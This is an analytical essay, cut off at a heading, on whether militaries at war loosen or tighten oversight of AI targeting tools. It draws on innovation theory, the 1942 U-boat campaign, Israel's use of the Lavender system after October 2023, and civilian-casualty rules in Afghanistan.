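Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, gives civilians a larger role. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), he argues that militaries left to themselves tend to keep their doctrine, and that political leaders force a change when danger grows. His best-known example is British air defence in the 1930s, when ministers pushed fighters on an air force that preferred bombers. Rosen replies, according to the course notes, that the air force had already built much of the warning and control system before ministers stepped in, which is why it could adopt radar so easily. He adds that civilians rarely control promotions. When President Kennedy pressed the US Army to take up counterinsurgency, the army complied on paper but resisted in practice.

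Posen's theory predicts that AI rules will change when a president or legislature insists, as Trump did with his 90-day order on Directive 3000.09. Rosen's theory predicts that new rules may appear on time but make little difference if the officers who apply them were content with the old ones.

Murray (2009), in *Military Adaptation in War*, puts more weight on habits of mind. He finds that most military leaders try to impose their prewar ideas on the war in front of them, and that they adapt "only after great losses in men and national treasure." The American submarine force of 1941 is an example. *The American Wolf Packs* explains that the navy had meant its submarines to scout for the battle fleet and had not prepared their crews for a war on merchant shipping. For AI, the prewar idea is probably that the main problem is a robot weapon that picks its own target. The Pentagon's directive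 covers such weapons in detail and mostly leaves out software that only advises. If Murray is right, officials will hold to this idea until the software's advice causes a disaster too large to ignore.

Hoffman (2021), in *Mars Adapting*, asks why some militaries learn faster than others. He studied four American campaigns, one for each of four services, and found that the services differed in "organizational learning capacity", or how well a service turns individuals' experience into changes across the whole service. This capacity depends on leadership, culture, ways of learning such as after-action reviews, and ways of spreading lessons such as training and doctrine. A service can hold such reviews and still not learn. The Strategy Bridge's *Learning in Conflict #Reviewing Mars Adapting* describes the US Army in Vietnam diligently reviewing its operations by the standards of conventional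 war, which had little to do with the war it was fighting.

Hoffman uses the business theorist Chris Argyris's distinction between single-loop learning, in which an organisation adjusts its routines but keeps its assumptions, and double-loop learning, in which it questions those assumptions. Double-loop learning is much harder. Two of Hoffman's double-loop cases, pacification in Vietnam and the purchase of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq, required intervention from outside the service, so he gives Posen some support. Raising the confidence score at which a program flags a target would be single-loop learning. Asking whether the program should nominate people as targets at all would be double-loop learning, and Hoffman's cases suggest that it would be slow without outside pressure.

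But all of Hoffman's cases are American, and three of the four come from limited wars that the services regarded as aberrations. The reviewer Martijn van der Vorm, a Dutch officer, thinks Hoffman says too little about this. The US Air Force discarded its lessons from Korea once the war ended, and a country fighting for survival might be less inclined to do that.

### Why AI makes more work for an organisation

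In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay of the Georgia Institute of Technology uses economics to identify a difficulty specific to AI. Today's AI makes predictions, meaning that it uses stored information to fill in missing information, such as the best route across a city or the name of an object in a photograph. As prediction gets cheaper, the things a user must add to it, including data and judgement, become more valuable. Judgement means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Software might estimate an 80 per cent chance that a parked van holds a mortar, but somebody has to decide whether 80 per cent is enough when the van is outside a clinic.

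Companies get data and judgement from institutions, which Lindsay defines as the shared rules and expectations that let people work together. A ride-hailing firm can automate its routes and bills because it has standard maps and records of earlier trips, but a person still drives through the crowded streets. In war, enemies hide, lie and change their methods, so old data becomes misleading. Services, allies and politicians also disagree about what the war is for and whom they may attack, so the software has no settled judgement to work from.

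Lindsay tests this against eight conditions for successful machine learning, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of recorded examples, and clear feedback against a clear goal. It should not require long chains of reasoning, a detailed explanation of each decision, or physical dexterity. Users should be able to tolerate errors, and the pattern the machine learns should not change quickly. Combat meets almost none of these conditions. Commanders do tolerate some errors, though not in a hostage rescue. If AI speeds up war, as its advocates hope, the patterns it has learned will go out of date sooner.

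Part of the list is out of date. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, from 2025, describes software agents that read doctrine manuals, draft plans and generate courses of action. These tasks involve more reasoning and background knowledge than Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought suitable for machine learning. Lindsay's point about judgement has held up better, because making a model more capable does not settle an argument between two allies about whether a power station is a legitimate target.

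He concludes that AI will make military organisations "more reliant on people, not less." People have to negotiate for data that another agency owns, check whether the enemy has tampered with it, repair the system when it breaks, and decide when to switch it off. Enemies add to this work because they have a reason to attack the data and clear judgement that the force depends on. They might move the fighting to places the software was never trained on, or begin harming civilians in new ways, and commanders would then have to rethink their targeting guidance mid-campaign.

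Lindsay draws most heavily on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile-defence programme and published his reasons in 1985. Parnas wrote that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field. Helicopters carried programmers out to navy ships, and visitors to Vietnam could find debugging notes on the walls of trucks that housed computers. A missile defence would have to work the first time, in a battle of 30 to 90 minutes, with no chance for programmers to fly out and fix it.

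The American University article takes the opposite view of staff size. It was written by a scholar and US Army reserve officer who complains that headquarters have grown since Napoleon because staffs added people to handle each new kind of information. He thinks AI agents can reverse this. His team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested several designs for an AI-assisted staff in three scenarios, including a blockade and an invasion of Taiwan, and the best design kept people and agents in continuous exchange. But he says the US military would have to overhaul its doctrine and training, test its agents against cyberattack, and teach officers how to build them. Both men could be right if planning cells shrink while offices grow to test, secure and correct the agents, much of which is oversight.

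### The war against the U-boats

Eliot Cohen and John Gooch sort military disasters into failures to learn, to anticipate and to adapt (Sloan 2019). Their book *Military Misfortunes* (1990) treats the American defence against German submarines in 1942 as a failure to learn. They argue that the US Navy lacked an organisation that could use the technology and knowledge it already had, including what the British had told it.

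After Germany declared war on the United States in December 1941, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, needed five weeks to get his first five boats across the Atlantic. They attacked on 13 January 1942 and found conditions much like those of peacetime. *Beating Drumbeat* (Miller, Jappert and Jackson, 2023), citing Dönitz's memoirs, reports that by the end of July his boats had sunk 585 ships of 3.08 million tons in American waters, including the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico, for the loss of six U-boats. He could keep only six to eight boats there at a time. According to a history at the U-boat Archive, 53 ships were lost in the first 76 days, apparently along the north-eastern coast alone, and insurers stopped writing marine policies.

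By the end of 1940 the British had relearned from experience that ships in a convoy, however light the escort, were safer than ships sailing alone. The head of the Royal Navy was in Washington in December 1941 to improve cooperation, and the Admiralty's policy was to share nearly everything it had learned. But when Admiral Ernest King, who led the US Navy, asked his regional commanders about coastal convoys, they advised against using them because they believed a poorly protected convoy was in more danger than scattered ships.

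American destroyer officers also saw their job as hunting submarines. They chased reports, many of them false, and left merchant ships unprotected. Rosen's idea of a measure of effectiveness helps explain the mistake, because a navy that counts submarines sunk rather than cargoes delivered will send its destroyers hunting instead of keeping them with the merchant ships. In March 1942 King set up a unit, helped by civilian scientists, to bring together analysis, training and tactics. The scientists' studies confirmed the British reports, and the preference for hunting began to weaken.

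King accepted other British advice at once. A British officer, Rodger Winn, came to persuade him that the navy needed a centre like London's to track U-boats and warn shipping. Winn expected resistance, but King was receptive and the navy quickly built one. The tracking room was easier to accept because it added a service that everybody could use, whereas convoys meant taking escorts and aircraft from other commands and telling captains that their idea of the mission was wrong. This explanation is an inference, but it fits Hoffman's distinction between the two kinds of learning.

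Aircraft raised a harder problem because they belonged to two services. Congress had given land-based aviation to the army and left the navy with aircraft that served the fleet. Agreements in 1931 and 1935 were supposed to settle who would defend the coast, but the second made responsibility depend on the enemy's "apparent" intentions. Army crews could not train more than 100 miles out without the navy's approval, so they practised bombing on land. When they entered the war, they were neither responsible for fighting submarines nor trained to do it, according to ibiblio's *The AAF in the Battle of the Atlantic*. When the navy asked for help, the army eventually supplied about 50 bombers, which at first flew two patrols a day from three airfields and had no radar. The army later created an Antisubmarine Command, which its own historians, quoted at the U-boat Archive, trace to "necessity and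 confused jurisdiction."

The navy introduced convoys in stages. On 1 April Rear Admiral Adolphus Andrews, who commanded the eastern sea frontier, began moving ships by day between protected anchorages, where they stayed overnight. The navy set up a section for convoys and routing on 15 May. That month 41 ships were lost in the Gulf of Mexico, more than half of them tankers, the worst monthly loss in any one area during the campaign. A full system of interlocking convoys with air cover began in late August, over seven months after the first attack, and losses then dropped steeply.

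The navy had a reasonable excuse for not starting coastal convoys sooner. An operations-research report reproduced by ibiblio says it had too few ships and aircraft. The Pacific war had taken many of its escorts, it had given 50 destroyers to Britain in 1940, and King chose to protect troopships before cargo. Extra ships were also part of the eventual solution. By the end of March the British had lent the navy 10 corvettes and 24 armed trawlers.

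But a shortage of ships cannot explain why the coast stayed lit. Officials held back from enforcing a coastal blackout partly out of concern for tourism, and some places did not have one until May. Ending the coastal offensive also did not take a huge fleet. It took about 14 destroyers and 35 smaller escorts, in seven groups, according to HistoryNet. Miller and colleagues think that extra destroyers would have been wasted in early 1942 without convoys to protect. Cohen and Gooch's argument is therefore convincing about how badly the navy used its ships. It is somewhat less convincing about when full convoys could have begun, because the navy may not have had even those 49 escorts to spare in January.

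The navy still had no single anti-submarine command after coastal convoys improved. The U-boats moved back to the mid-Atlantic, and separate American bodies went on handling intelligence, research, training and routing. Severe weather that winter hampered the U-boats, but the Allies also lost 91 merchant ships to it in the Atlantic. In March 1943 enemy action sank 95 more in the Atlantic and Arctic. King then reorganised, and on 20 May 1943 he created Tenth Fleet, which had a small staff and no ships, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic*.

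Tenth Fleet mostly brought together groups that already existed. It used King's own intelligence division, took over the convoy section and drew on the civilian scientists. From June the navy also published a monthly bulletin of lessons, which Tenth Fleet's staff helped to write. King named himself commander so that nobody could doubt its importance, but he had no time to run it, so his chief of staff, Rear Admiral Francis Low, ran it for him. To avoid a quarrel, Tenth Fleet sent the Atlantic Fleet "suggestions" about convoys, and the Atlantic Fleet's commander turned them into orders.

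The navy created a single anti-submarine command sixteen months after the first attack, but only about seven weeks after the end of that bad March. It spent most of those sixteen months getting to the point of decision. The reorganisation itself was quick because King already had authority over nearly all the parts.

Tenth Fleet's effect is hard to isolate. The average number of U-boats at sea each day fell from 108 when it began work to 51 in August. However, Dönitz withdrew his boats from the main North Atlantic convoy routes on 24 May, four days after King created the new command, because of losses it had not caused. Naval History and Heritage Command thinks the Allies would very likely have won without Tenth Fleet, but that it helped them win sooner. This is close to what Rosen's theory would predict, since the reform was sound but came after most of the damage.

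### What holds a change back

These works describe five general obstacles. The right-hand column gives the form each one might take in the oversight of AI.

| Obstacle | How it slows change | Possible form in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Service rivalry | Missions bring money, so each service guards its own and agreements stay vague at the boundary | Two services share a targeting network and neither trusts the other's tests |
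| Routines | Bureaucracies exist to do a task the same way each time, so their members improve the routine before they question it | Reviewers test frequently updated software as if it were a finished missile |
| Careers | Ambitious officers avoid work that does not lead to promotion | Few capable officers choose auditing over command |
| Secrecy | People who could spot a fault lack access, and a public that hears nothing applies no pressure | One unit's record of errors never reaches another unit with the same software |
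| Scarce staff time | The people who could redesign a system are busy running it | The same few experts fix faults, investigate errors and draft rules |

The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation* quotes Rosen's remark that military organisations have trouble changing because "they are designed not to change." Some of this slowness is useful and comes with having rules at all, because an approval process that any commander could rewrite in a bad week would give little protection.

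Career concerns were a clear obstacle in 1942, when most naval officers regarded anti-submarine work as a dull secondary mission. The submarine force dealt with a similar problem by removing cautious captains and promoting younger ones, who sank far more than their share of ships. Merit is harder to judge in oversight, because the best result of a careful review is often that nothing happens.

Secrecy kept information from the public as well as from staffs. American propaganda played down the early shipping losses and invented successes against the U-boats, so most citizens did not know how badly the campaign was going. In Posen's theory, civilians push a military to change, but they can hardly do so over a failure they have not heard of. Lindsay thinks classification also makes AI harder to maintain inside the organisation, because people who need data to correct a system must first bargain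 for access to it.

A shortage of staff time slows even leaders who want change. The army's bomber crews had to learn anti-submarine tactics on operational patrols because nobody could spare them for training. A military that adds AI under the same pressure takes on the extra work Lindsay describes when it has the fewest people free to do it.

### Would software and small units be faster?

The best direct reply to Rosen is *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal by Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel. Zhuiko accepts Rosen's account of how innovation works but says it describes how fast a military could innovate before digital technology. The armies Rosen studied had central laboratories and long testing cycles, whereas a drone unit can buy commercial parts, change its software, try the result in combat and hear from other units almost at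 once. Zhuiko says the separate drone branch that Ukraine founded after about two years of full-scale war meets Rosen's own definition of an innovation.

He also disputes where innovation starts. In Ukraine, small units and volunteers experimented, the successful ones attracted money, and the leadership then made their methods official. The unit led by Robert Brovdi, known as Madyar, became the template for the drone forces. In this account, senior officers matter mainly because they combine what others have invented. During the wartime spread of combat information centres, individual ships worked out the method, which suggests that even a fleet can learn partly in this way.

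The reply considerably weakens the argument that routines are an obstacle. A small unit has few routines to defend, and an engineer can reverse a bad software change the next day, which nobody could do with a badly designed destroyer. The reply also weakens the argument about careers, at least for people who fight well with drones. Brovdi's example gives other commanders a reason to experiment, but much less reason to become good at checking their software for errors.

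Local learning can also fail to reach the people who write the rules. Dyson notes in *The Military as a Learning Organisation* that a military can change significantly in the field without ever writing the change into doctrine. That is useful in a fight, but the rules may then govern a practice that units have abandoned. Michael Hunzeker, who studied learning on the Western Front, says in the CIMSEC interview *Dying to Learn* that centralisation and decentralisation each suit some tasks and hinder others. Small units are probably the right place to work out a better way to fly under jamming. But if a model misidentifies ambulances once in every few hundred strikes, a single crew might never notice the pattern, so finding it is a task for someone who can see the records of many units.

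Aggressive new captains quickly changed American submarine tactics, but according to the course notes on Rosen, the navy was slow to understand how sinking merchant ships was affecting Japan's economy. Captains could not see that effect from sea. The navy undervalued its own success until someone ashore combined the patrol reports with evidence about Japanese industry. Crews using an AI system would likewise be unable to see its total effect on civilians, and secrecy would keep many of them from sharing what they had observed.

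Rivalry between services also continues in wartime. A brigade can rewrite the software on its own drones, but it cannot order another service to share data or accept a common test. King could bring most of the navy's anti-submarine work together under Tenth Fleet because he already commanded the navy, but he had no such authority over the army's bombers.

More frequent software releases make the shortage of staff time worse. Suppose a supplier releases a new version every week and a team of testers needs three weeks to check one. If the team checks every version, the queue grows by two versions every three weeks. Troops can wait and fall further behind the enemy, or they can install untested software. The military could hire more testers, but they take time to train, and the people best able to train them are already busy testing.

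## The view that war loosens oversight faster than it tightens it

On a third view, militaries at war can change some rules quickly, but they loosen oversight faster than they tighten it. A permission works as soon as officers read it, because it lets them do what they already want and know how to do. A safeguard usually gives people extra work, so it needs staff, data, training and someone to enforce it, all of which are scarce in an emergency. For example, a commander can clear a backlog of software tests in an afternoon by waiving them, but building up a large enough team of testers might take a year.

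This view has no leading advocate comparable to Rosen and is inferred from a handful of cases. Other writers have made parts of the argument. Mako, for example, warns that formal rules will follow practice in Ukraine. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, concludes that Israel's use of AI tools had more to do with speed than accuracy. Its author had earlier thought that one of these tools played only a limited role in targeting.

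The view needs a qualification, because a commander can also tighten oversight quickly by forbidding something in a one-line order or halving a limit overnight. Tightening is slower when it adds checks that a person has to carry out, such as reading the intelligence on a target before a strike or counting the dead after it.

### Israel's orders of October 2023

Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel at about 6.30 a.m. on 7 October 2023, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m., less than seven hours after the attack began, the high command of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave mid-ranking officers authority to attack thousands of sites in Gaza, according to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation of December 2024.

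The order reportedly let these officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, including strikes on low-ranking members of Hamas. In earlier operations, officers had approved most strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, though they sometimes accepted up to five and rarely ten or more. A senior officer told the newspaper that the army believed Israel's existence was in danger and feared a second invasion from Lebanon. The army wanted thousands of strikes quickly, and senior commanders could not approve them all.

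A second order, issued at 10.50 p.m. on 8 October, reportedly allowed strikes that together put up to 500 civilians at risk each day. The army removed this limit two days later. IDF sources described the limit as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, told the newspaper that officers might have read it as a quota.

Units changed their behaviour almost at once. The Israeli air force dropped more than 6,000 bombs in the first week, according to its figures in Asharq Al-Awsat's *تقرير*, an Arabic summary of a 2026 *Le Monde* article. Ynet's account compares two attacks on the same man, Shaldan al-Najjar of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2014 the army telephoned his neighbours and fired a small warning munition at his roof, and everyone got out, including him. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before it bombed a house he was visiting, killing him and 20 members of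 his extended family.

### How Lavender's lists became instructions

The wider orders created more work than analysts could do by hand. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the army had previously bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to confirm the person's rank, find the address and establish that the person was at home. After 7 October the army authorised such strikes on every member of Hamas's armed wing. The list of targets grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, and the army turned to software to fill it.

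According to these officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on how closely their behaviour, such as how they communicated, matched that of known militants. In Woodcock and Rehak (2026), *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender and the law of war, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock explains that users can set a threshold and treat everyone who scores above it as a target.

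At first, officers used Lavender's lists only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent of the people on it belonged to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists and told officers to treat a name on them much like an order. Officers no longer had to ask why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

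The only remaining check on junior targets was for an officer to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each name. This check could not catch a male civilian whom the software had listed by mistake. B. said the most common error occurred when a Hamas member's phone had passed to a son, a brother or a stranger.

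At its peak the system listed 37,000 people. One officer spending 20 seconds on each could review them all in about 206 hours. If each review had taken an hour, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would have needed 37 days. An order could end the hour-long reviews immediately, but restoring them would have required the analysts.

The army also stopped doing its usual check after strikes on junior targets. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to learn whether the target had died and who had died with him. Abraham's sources said that in this war they often knew neither. Without that information, the army could not easily have found out whether Lavender was still right nine times out of ten.

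### What the sample could establish

A sample of several hundred names is large enough to estimate a list's overall accuracy. If staff checked 400 random names and 90 per cent were correct, the accuracy of the whole list would probably be between 87 and 93 per cent. Commanders could therefore expect roughly one name in ten to be wrong, or about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000.

But the estimate applied only to the list the staff had sampled. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the score that made someone a target. As an invented example, suppose the original threshold gave 20,000 names at 90 per cent accuracy and a lower one added 17,000 at 70 per cent. The combined list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent. The army would have needed a new sample after each change, and Abraham mentions only one sample.

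The meaning of "correct" was also doubtful. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. A checker who counted such people as Hamas would have marked the software correct for listing them. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

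Even a perfect list would not have shown who else was in a target's house. Officers told Abraham that software estimated the number of people inside from how many had lived there before the war and what share of the neighbourhood had apparently left. If half the neighbourhood had left, the software counted a house of ten as a house of five, although families fleeing other areas might have moved in. Some bombs also fell hours after the tracking software had reported the target at home, and sometimes he had left by then.

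### Documents, testimony and denials

The public evidence for these claims varies in quality. The *New York Times* said it had reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and other sources, over 25 of whom had helped approve strikes. The account of Lavender's approval relies much more on anonymous officers.

| Claim | Evidence for it | IDF position |
|---|---|---|
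| The army widened officers' authority on 7 October | Documents and interviews, reported by Ynet | Confirms that approval rules changed, and says it obeyed the law |
| Officers could risk 15 to 20 civilians for a junior target | Two separate investigations | Says it assesses every strike individually |
| A sample check led to wide use of Lavender | Abraham's anonymous sources | Says Lavender is a database and not a list of approved targets |
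| An officer spent about 20 seconds on a name | One anonymous officer | Says its directives require an independent check |

The claim that authority widened is the best supported, because the army confirms that the rules changed. The 20-second figure is the least supported, because Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which reproduces the English passage, attributes it to a single source describing personal practice. Other officers may have taken longer or skipped the check.

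In its written response to the *Guardian*, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It said the database only cross-references intelligence, and that analysts must verify each target independently. The response describes what the directives require, while Abraham's sources describe what people did, so both could be accurate. The statement that legal policy "did not change during the course of the war" concerns only whether members of armed groups are lawful targets. The army could keep that rule while changing who approved strikes and how many civilians a strike could put at risk.

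A military source gave a fuller defence in September 2026, in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. The source said that a strike passes through intelligence work, operational planning, legal review and a commander's authorisation, and that new information can still stop it afterwards. Anonymous critics, the source said, usually know only the intelligence stage. This is a reasonable objection to analysts' testimony, since analysts would not see a lawyer reject a strike. It is weaker against Abraham's witness A., who served in a target operations room and said that the accepted number of civilians applied to all junior targets, without weighing each case.

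### Later tightening in Israel

The army began to tighten some rules in November 2023, four to eight weeks after the first order. It used fewer bombs and halved the number of civilians officers could put at risk in strikes on low-priority targets. But the rules stayed far more permissive than before the war, according to Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, another summary of the *New York Times* investigation.

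Abraham's sources attributed the change to pressure from the United States and to commanders' wish to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah. They also said that bombing had destroyed or damaged most homes and displaced most of the population, which made software that linked people to houses less useful. Because the army tightened its limits when it had less use for the looser ones, the change is weak evidence that it had learned from its errors. The accounts describe lower numerical limits, but none describes the army restoring the check after strikes on junior targets.

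In August 2025 Abraham and a *Guardian* journalist reported that classified Israeli data implied that 83 per cent of the people killed in the first 19 months were civilians. That figure covers the whole campaign, so it cannot isolate Lavender's effect. The following month Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff when the war began, told residents of an Israeli town that the army "took the gloves off from the first minute" and that no legal authority had ever limited him. *IDF Vets*, an article in the progressive American outlet Common Dreams, reports both. Halevi's remark matters because he made it publicly under his own name. His claim about legal authority could mean that he never proposed anything unlawful, or that legal review restrained him very little.

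In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers and officers. The IDF rejected it because nobody could verify the witnesses' identities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary wins Special Jury Prize in Venice with Gaza war claims*. Some may be the same people Abraham interviewed in 2024, so the film is not fully independent confirmation. The newspaper *Haaretz* and the veterans' group Breaking the Silence gathered testimony that is more useful as independent confirmation.

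The new testimony also conflicts on details. On 31 October 2023 the army bombed several occupied buildings in Jabalia to kill a Hamas battalion commander in a tunnel beneath them. Common Dreams, citing *Haaretz*, says the army forecast about 100 people killed or wounded. Asharq Al-Awsat, citing *Le Monde*, says the first estimate was about 300 casualties. One veteran said the decision went to the chief of staff, so the army had not delegated its largest strikes as it had strikes on junior targets.

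Enforcement has been slower than the original orders, one of which took less than seven hours. Nearly three years after that order, the army had referred about 150 incidents to military prosecutors, who had opened criminal proceedings in at least two, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

### Afghanistan, where the rules got tighter

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan, by contrast, tightened its rules during the war. On 22 August 2008 an American air strike hit the village of Azizabad. The United Nations concluded that about 90 civilians had died, while American commanders first admitted to between five and seven, and later to 33. Eleven days after the strike General David McKiernan, who commanded the force, issued a tactical directive, an order on how his troops should use force. It called for restraint, proportionate force and Afghan troops to lead searches of homes. He issued a revised version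 on 30 December.

His headquarters also created a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell in 2008. Units reported incidents in which they might have harmed civilians, and the cell recorded them alongside allegations from outside the force. Commanders could use these records to see patterns that a single unit might miss, such as repeated shootings at checkpoints. In 2011, the force replaced the cell with a larger Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team.

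The first directives did not prevent more civilian deaths. In May 2009 American aircraft bombed a village in Farah province. A US military review estimated that at least 26 civilians had died, while Afghanistan's human rights commission put the number at 86. The review also found that the crews had not followed all the guidance in force.

General Stanley McChrystal, who had let subordinates approve more raids in Iraq, took command that June and issued a stricter directive about three weeks later. It allowed air strikes and artillery fire on homes only under limited conditions and told leaders to accept that some insurgents would get away. Troops could still call for such fire in self-defence if they had no other option. In January 2010 he added rules for night raids, though raids became more frequent that year. His successor, General David Petraeus, issued another directive in August 2010.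 It kept the main limits but stressed self-defence and forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval.

The UN mission in Afghanistan published these counts of civilian deaths. "Pro-government forces" includes Afghan troops as well as foreign ones.

| Year | Deaths caused by all sides | Deaths caused by pro-government forces | Of these, deaths from air attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
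| 2008 | 2,118 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 2,412 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 2,777 | 440 | 171 |

Deaths caused by pro-government forces fell by 47 per cent in two years, and deaths from air attacks fell by 69 per cent. Total deaths rose because insurgents killed many more people. The directives probably caused much of the fall, since foreign troop numbers and the amount of fighting both grew, but the extra ground troops may also have contributed by giving commanders alternatives to bombing.

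Many soldiers thought that the rules behind this improvement were getting troops killed. The dispute was fiercest over an ambush at Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan, in September 2009. Officers at a nearby base refused or delayed requests for artillery and air support, and five Americans died, one of them weeks later. Some survivors and relatives blamed McChrystal's directive. Army investigators instead blamed negligent leadership at the base. Both may be partly right, because a written exception for self-defence doesn't help troops much if a cautious officer is slow to apply it. Petraeus's ban on extra restrictions suggests that he thought some units had been stricter than the directive required.

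The casualty totals do not settle the argument. American deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, but troop numbers roughly tripled over that period, and many of the new troops went to the most violent provinces. The risk to each soldier therefore rose much less than the total did. Restraint may also have protected some troops. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Luke Condra and colleagues, 2010) estimated that a typical incident in which the foreign force killed civilians led to about six extra attacks in that district over the next six weeks. This would have been little comfort to a patrol under fire, since any benefit from restraint might have gone to a different unit a month later.

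Afghanistan therefore disproves the strong claim that war can only loosen oversight. The timing is less encouraging, because although McKiernan responded to the Azizabad airstrike within eleven days, the war was by then almost seven years old.

### The American programme to reduce civilian harm

The Pentagon later tried to make this kind of work permanent. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and newspaper investigations that year exposed many other errors. On 27 January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered officials to write a plan within 90 days. The Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan on 25 August, about seven months after his order.

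The plan had eleven objectives. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study the problem and advise commanders, and placed specialists in operational headquarters. It also called for a common system to record harm and for staffs to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. This bias matters for AI targeting because an officer who sees a high score next to a name may interpret everything else about the person to fit it. Instruction 3000.17 made the plan standing policy on 21 December 2023, nearly 23 months after Austin's order. The Pentagon expected to need until fiscal year 2025 to put the whole plan into effect.

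Hegseth became secretary on 25 January 2025. Within six weeks, American newspapers were reporting that the Pentagon intended to close both the office that ran the programme and the centre, though the policy had taken almost two years to write. Congress had put the centre into law, so the secretary could not properly abolish it by memo, but he could leave it with too few people to do its job. Former staff have since described deep cuts, which began about a year before the Minab school strike in Iran.

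The programme is good evidence that a military can cut oversight faster than it can build it, but it does little to show that war is the cause. Austin's staff wrote the plan after American troops had left Afghanistan, and the cuts came after an election and reflected a new secretary's priorities. Governments can also remove safeguards quickly in peacetime, though the effects may not show until the next war.

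### When a force can tighten its rules in wartime

Commanders in Afghanistan thought civilian deaths were helping the enemy. McChrystal warned in his directive that troops could win fights and still lose the war if they alienated the population, so he had a military reason for restraint as well as legal and moral ones. Israeli commanders in October 2023 reportedly thought they had to destroy as much of Hamas as they could, as fast as possible. Both forces faced foreign criticism, but only the force in Afghanistan made limiting civilian deaths central to its plan for winning.

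The force in Afghanistan could also enforce much of its rule through the officers who controlled aircraft. Patrols usually had to ask for air support, so these officers could refuse a strike without first retraining every soldier. A rule that requires thousands of people to think more carefully in private is much harder to enforce. An AI targeting system may allow similar control if only a few people set its threshold or release its lists, but that control disappears if any officer can add names. One of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to a home-tracking system in one day, on their own initiative, because the number of strikes had fallen.

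Somebody also has to count the results. The tracking cell gave commanders their own records, and the UN published figures that commanders could not alter. President Hamid Karzai repeatedly protested about civilian deaths, which made those figures harder to ignore. Israel's army reportedly stopped checking the results of strikes on junior targets when it began to rely on software to choose those targets.

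Finally, a force needs enough time and people to do the extra work. Afghanistan was a long war far from the United States, and American commanders could let an insurgent escape without endangering an American city. A country that fears invasion can less easily wait, so it has more reason to train staff for this work beforehand. Even in such a war, some checks take little time or staff. If Lavender worked as the officers described, the army could have checked another few hundred names drawn at random, as it had already done once, to find out whether a lower threshold had made the list worse. It did not need to review 37,000 files.

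## Whether oversight should be redesigned during a war at all

A military at war may not need to redesign its oversight of AI if its commanders already have enough authority to check the systems they use. A senior Israeli officer, for example, could have ordered a second sample of Lavender's list without any new regulation. Other people oppose redesign during a war because they think officials are then too hurried and too partial to write good limits. They want governments to settle the limits before any fighting starts. Few people hold either view without qualification, but both appear in current American, British and Australian arguments.

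### The argument that command is enough

When Bloomberg asked the Pentagon about its new targeting doctrine in June 2026, an official replied that "commanders remain in charge of every decision." According to NDTV, the doctrine makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. They must also make sure attacks comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tools they use.

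On this argument, responsibility comes with a person's post and does not depend on the tool. A colonel who orders a strike answers for it whether the target came from a scout, a photograph or a program. Setting up a new reviewing office during a war might even weaken that responsibility, because the colonel could rely on the reviewer's approval while the reviewer assumed the colonel had checked the details.

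RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* supports part of this argument. It says that commanders, analysts and technicians must answer for American strikes in Iran, even where AI tools helped with targeting. It also says that outsiders do not know how much human oversight there was, and that the Pentagon should explain how its internal processes are adapting to AI.

Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 also relies on commanders. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets it as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, but the memorandum's accountability clause is narrower. It forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and requires them to respect Americans' civil liberties and privacy. It makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations."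 The clause does not mention mistaken targets or foreign civilians.

A commander still answers for an unlawful strike, but under older law and doctrine. The White House wants yearly reviews of Directive 3000.09 after the coming update, so it evidently does not think command alone is enough.

### Can a commander judge a strike in 90 seconds?

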